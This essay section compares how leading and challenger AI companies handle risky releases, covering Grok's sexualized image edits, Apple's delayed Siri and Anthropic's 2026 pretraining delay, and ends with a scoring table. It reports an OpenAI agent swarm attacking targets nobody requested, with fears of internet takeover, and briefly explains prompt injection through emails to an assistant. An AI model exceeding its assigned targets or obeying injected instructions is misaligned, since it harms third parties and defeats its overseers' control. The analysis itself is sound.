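On 9 January 2026, X imposed its first major restriction, limiting image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but it also made the abuse something people could pay for. The British government called the restriction insulting to victims. About five days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

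Regulators took the images much more seriously than the antisemitic posts. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and soon ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

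Investors seemed less concerned. On 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. At the start of February, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Musk ran both companies, so that valuation is weak evidence of what an independent investor would have paid.

The images are an especially clear case of third-party harm. The women in them had not chosen to use Grok, so they could not avoid the harm by closing the window, as a user who dislikes Bing's insults can. xAI would pay for this harm only if regulators or courts forced it to, and it released the feature before they had.

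xAI's position as a challenger may not be the main reason it accepted the risk. Musk had promoted Grok as having fewer restrictions than its competitors, so some of what other companies saw as a risk was a selling point for xAI. Under the launch rule, loosening the safeguards increased both the gain and the chance of failure. Microsoft, by contrast, had nothing to gain from Bing threatening people. Anthropic was also a small challenger to ChatGPT in 2023, but it sold Claude to businesses partly on the model's reliability.

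### Apple delays Siri

Apple led the American phone market, and the iPhone brought in $201 billion in fiscal 2024, just over half of the company's revenue. In June 2024 Apple announced a rebuilt version of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, that was supposed to draw on a user's emails, messages and photographs and carry out tasks across apps. In a demonstration, someone asked when her mother's flight was landing, and Siri answered using an email and current flight data.

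Apple advertised these features with the iPhone 16 that autumn, before they worked. On 7 March 2025 it told the blogger John Gruber that "it's going to take us longer than we thought" to deliver them. At its developer conference in June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the work needed more time to meet the company's quality bar. In interviews that week he explained that Apple had built a first version that worked to some extent but wasn't reliable enough, and had decided to switch to a new design rather than keep fixing the old one.

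Bloomberg had reported in March that Robby Walker, who managed the Siri team, told his staff the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. That failure rate is a much bigger problem for an assistant that sends messages on someone's behalf than for one that answers trivia questions.

Simon Willison suspected that prompt injection was a further reason. An assistant that reads someone's email and can also take actions is an ideal target, because a stranger could send an email containing hidden instructions. Apple has not confirmed this, but the reason it published, quality, could easily include this concern.

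Apple had also just had a smaller AI failure. In the autumn of 2024, iPhones began using AI to summarize notifications. In December the BBC complained that a summary had attributed to it a false report that a man accused of murder had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. It had therefore been willing to release a feature that could produce false headlines only a few months before it held back Siri.

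After delaying the new Siri, Apple withdrew a television advertisement that showed it, and customers sued the company for selling phones by advertising features that didn't exist. But iPhone revenue still rose 4% in the fiscal year to September 2025, and in the next quarter it was 23% higher than a year earlier. People don't readily replace a phone because its assistant is late, so Apple lost far less by waiting than Google might have lost in search.

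In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's own models, including those behind the new Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. They expected the new Siri to arrive that year. When Bloomberg reported in February that testing had run into more problems, Apple said the new Siri was still on track for 2026. That would be at least several months, and possibly more than a year, after the original date.

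It is unclear how much caution Apple's delay shows, because Apple didn't have a working assistant to release, whereas Google had a working chatbot in 2021 and chose not to release it. A less careful company might have released an assistant that failed a quarter of the time, as the makers of many early chatbots did, but even a reckless one would have had to finish building Siri before releasing it.

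### Anthropic delays its next model

When Anthropic withheld Claude in 2022, it was a small company with no customers to lose. By November 2026 it was one of the leading AI companies. Its public share sale that month raised $81 billion, the most in history, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

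Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, but there had been plenty of warnings. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

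Anthropic made several changes besides the training delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it had better classifiers to detect attempted misuse, which delayed some launches. It moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

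The pause had limits. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept access to every existing model, and that Anthropic had released its two newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Smaller research projects also continued, which Amodei said would make up for some, but far from all, of the delay.

How much the delay achieves depends heavily on these projects. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the delay's effect in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In its model, a six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. If researchers keep finding better methods while the large run waits, they can use them once it starts,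 so most of the six weeks isn't lost.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. In the same model, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these are medians from a very uncertain forecast. Lifland would prefer a full pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, so he had no reason to make a short delay look adequate.

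Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI yet barely change when dangerous AI arrives, because that depends on the progress of the whole field rather than on when one company finishes a particular model.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, whereas Alphabet's had fallen sharply when Bard made the company look slow and careless. That day's trading did not support the fear that investors will desert any company that slows down. But a single day's trading in a newly listed company proves little, and the shares may have risen for other reasons.

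Others doubted how much Anthropic was giving up. Karpf (2026), in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had written in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

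*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a leading company can do more to pull its competitors toward good practices, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei had already used the second point to explain why he withheld Claude. Anthropic therefore waited once with no market share and once as a leader, for partly the same reason. This suggests that its caution owes more to its founders' beliefs than to its market position.

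OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Both companies slowed down in 2026, which fits the idea that leaders wait, but they had also seen the same alarming evidence. Employees at the leading companies had seen it too, and 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. It asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI down, because every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

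### Scoring the cases

These cases are not a random sample. The four companies held different positions, and each decision attracted enough attention for outsiders to reconstruct it. Scandals and announced delays get more of that attention than uneventful launches and secret delays. Outsiders see almost no evidence when a company keeps a risky product in the laboratory for a year without announcing it, so the sample probably makes leaders look less cautious than they are.

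In the table, the prediction holds if a leader held something back or a challenger went ahead.

| Decision | Company's position | What it did | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, May 2024 | Leader in chatbots | Squeezed its tests into a week to keep the launch date | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Leader in chatbots | Released it despite testers' doubts, then withdrew it | No |
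| OpenAI: clause about rivals, April 2025 | Leader in chatbots | Allowed itself to lower safeguards under certain conditions | Not scored, since it released nothing |
| OpenAI: code red, December 2025 | Leader in chatbots | Hurried to improve ChatGPT and released GPT-5.2 | No |
| OpenAI: Astra, August and September 2026 | Among the leaders in AI models | Paused, then released it within weeks | Partly |
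| xAI: Grok's instructions and Grok 4, July 2025 | Challenger in chatbots | Loosened the instructions, then launched Grok 4 a day after the scandal | Yes |
| xAI: image editing, December 2025 | Challenger in chatbots | Released it with weak safeguards | Yes |
| Apple: notification summaries, 2024 | Leader in US phones | Released them, then suspended them for news | No |
| Apple: rebuilt Siri, March 2025 | Leader in US phones | Delayed it until at least 2026 | Yes |
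| Anthropic: next model and new releases, November 2026 | Among the leaders in AI models | Delayed training and paused general releases | Yes |

The prediction held in four cases, failed in four, and had a mixed result in one. It held twice for challengers, both times for xAI, whose owner had unusual views about what a chatbot should be allowed to do. For leaders, it held twice and failed four times.

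Apple led in phones but was far behind in AI assistants, so its results depend on the choice of market. If its position in assistants makes it a challenger, the delay to Siri changes from a success for the prediction to a failure, and the notification summaries change from a failure to a success, but the total stays the same.
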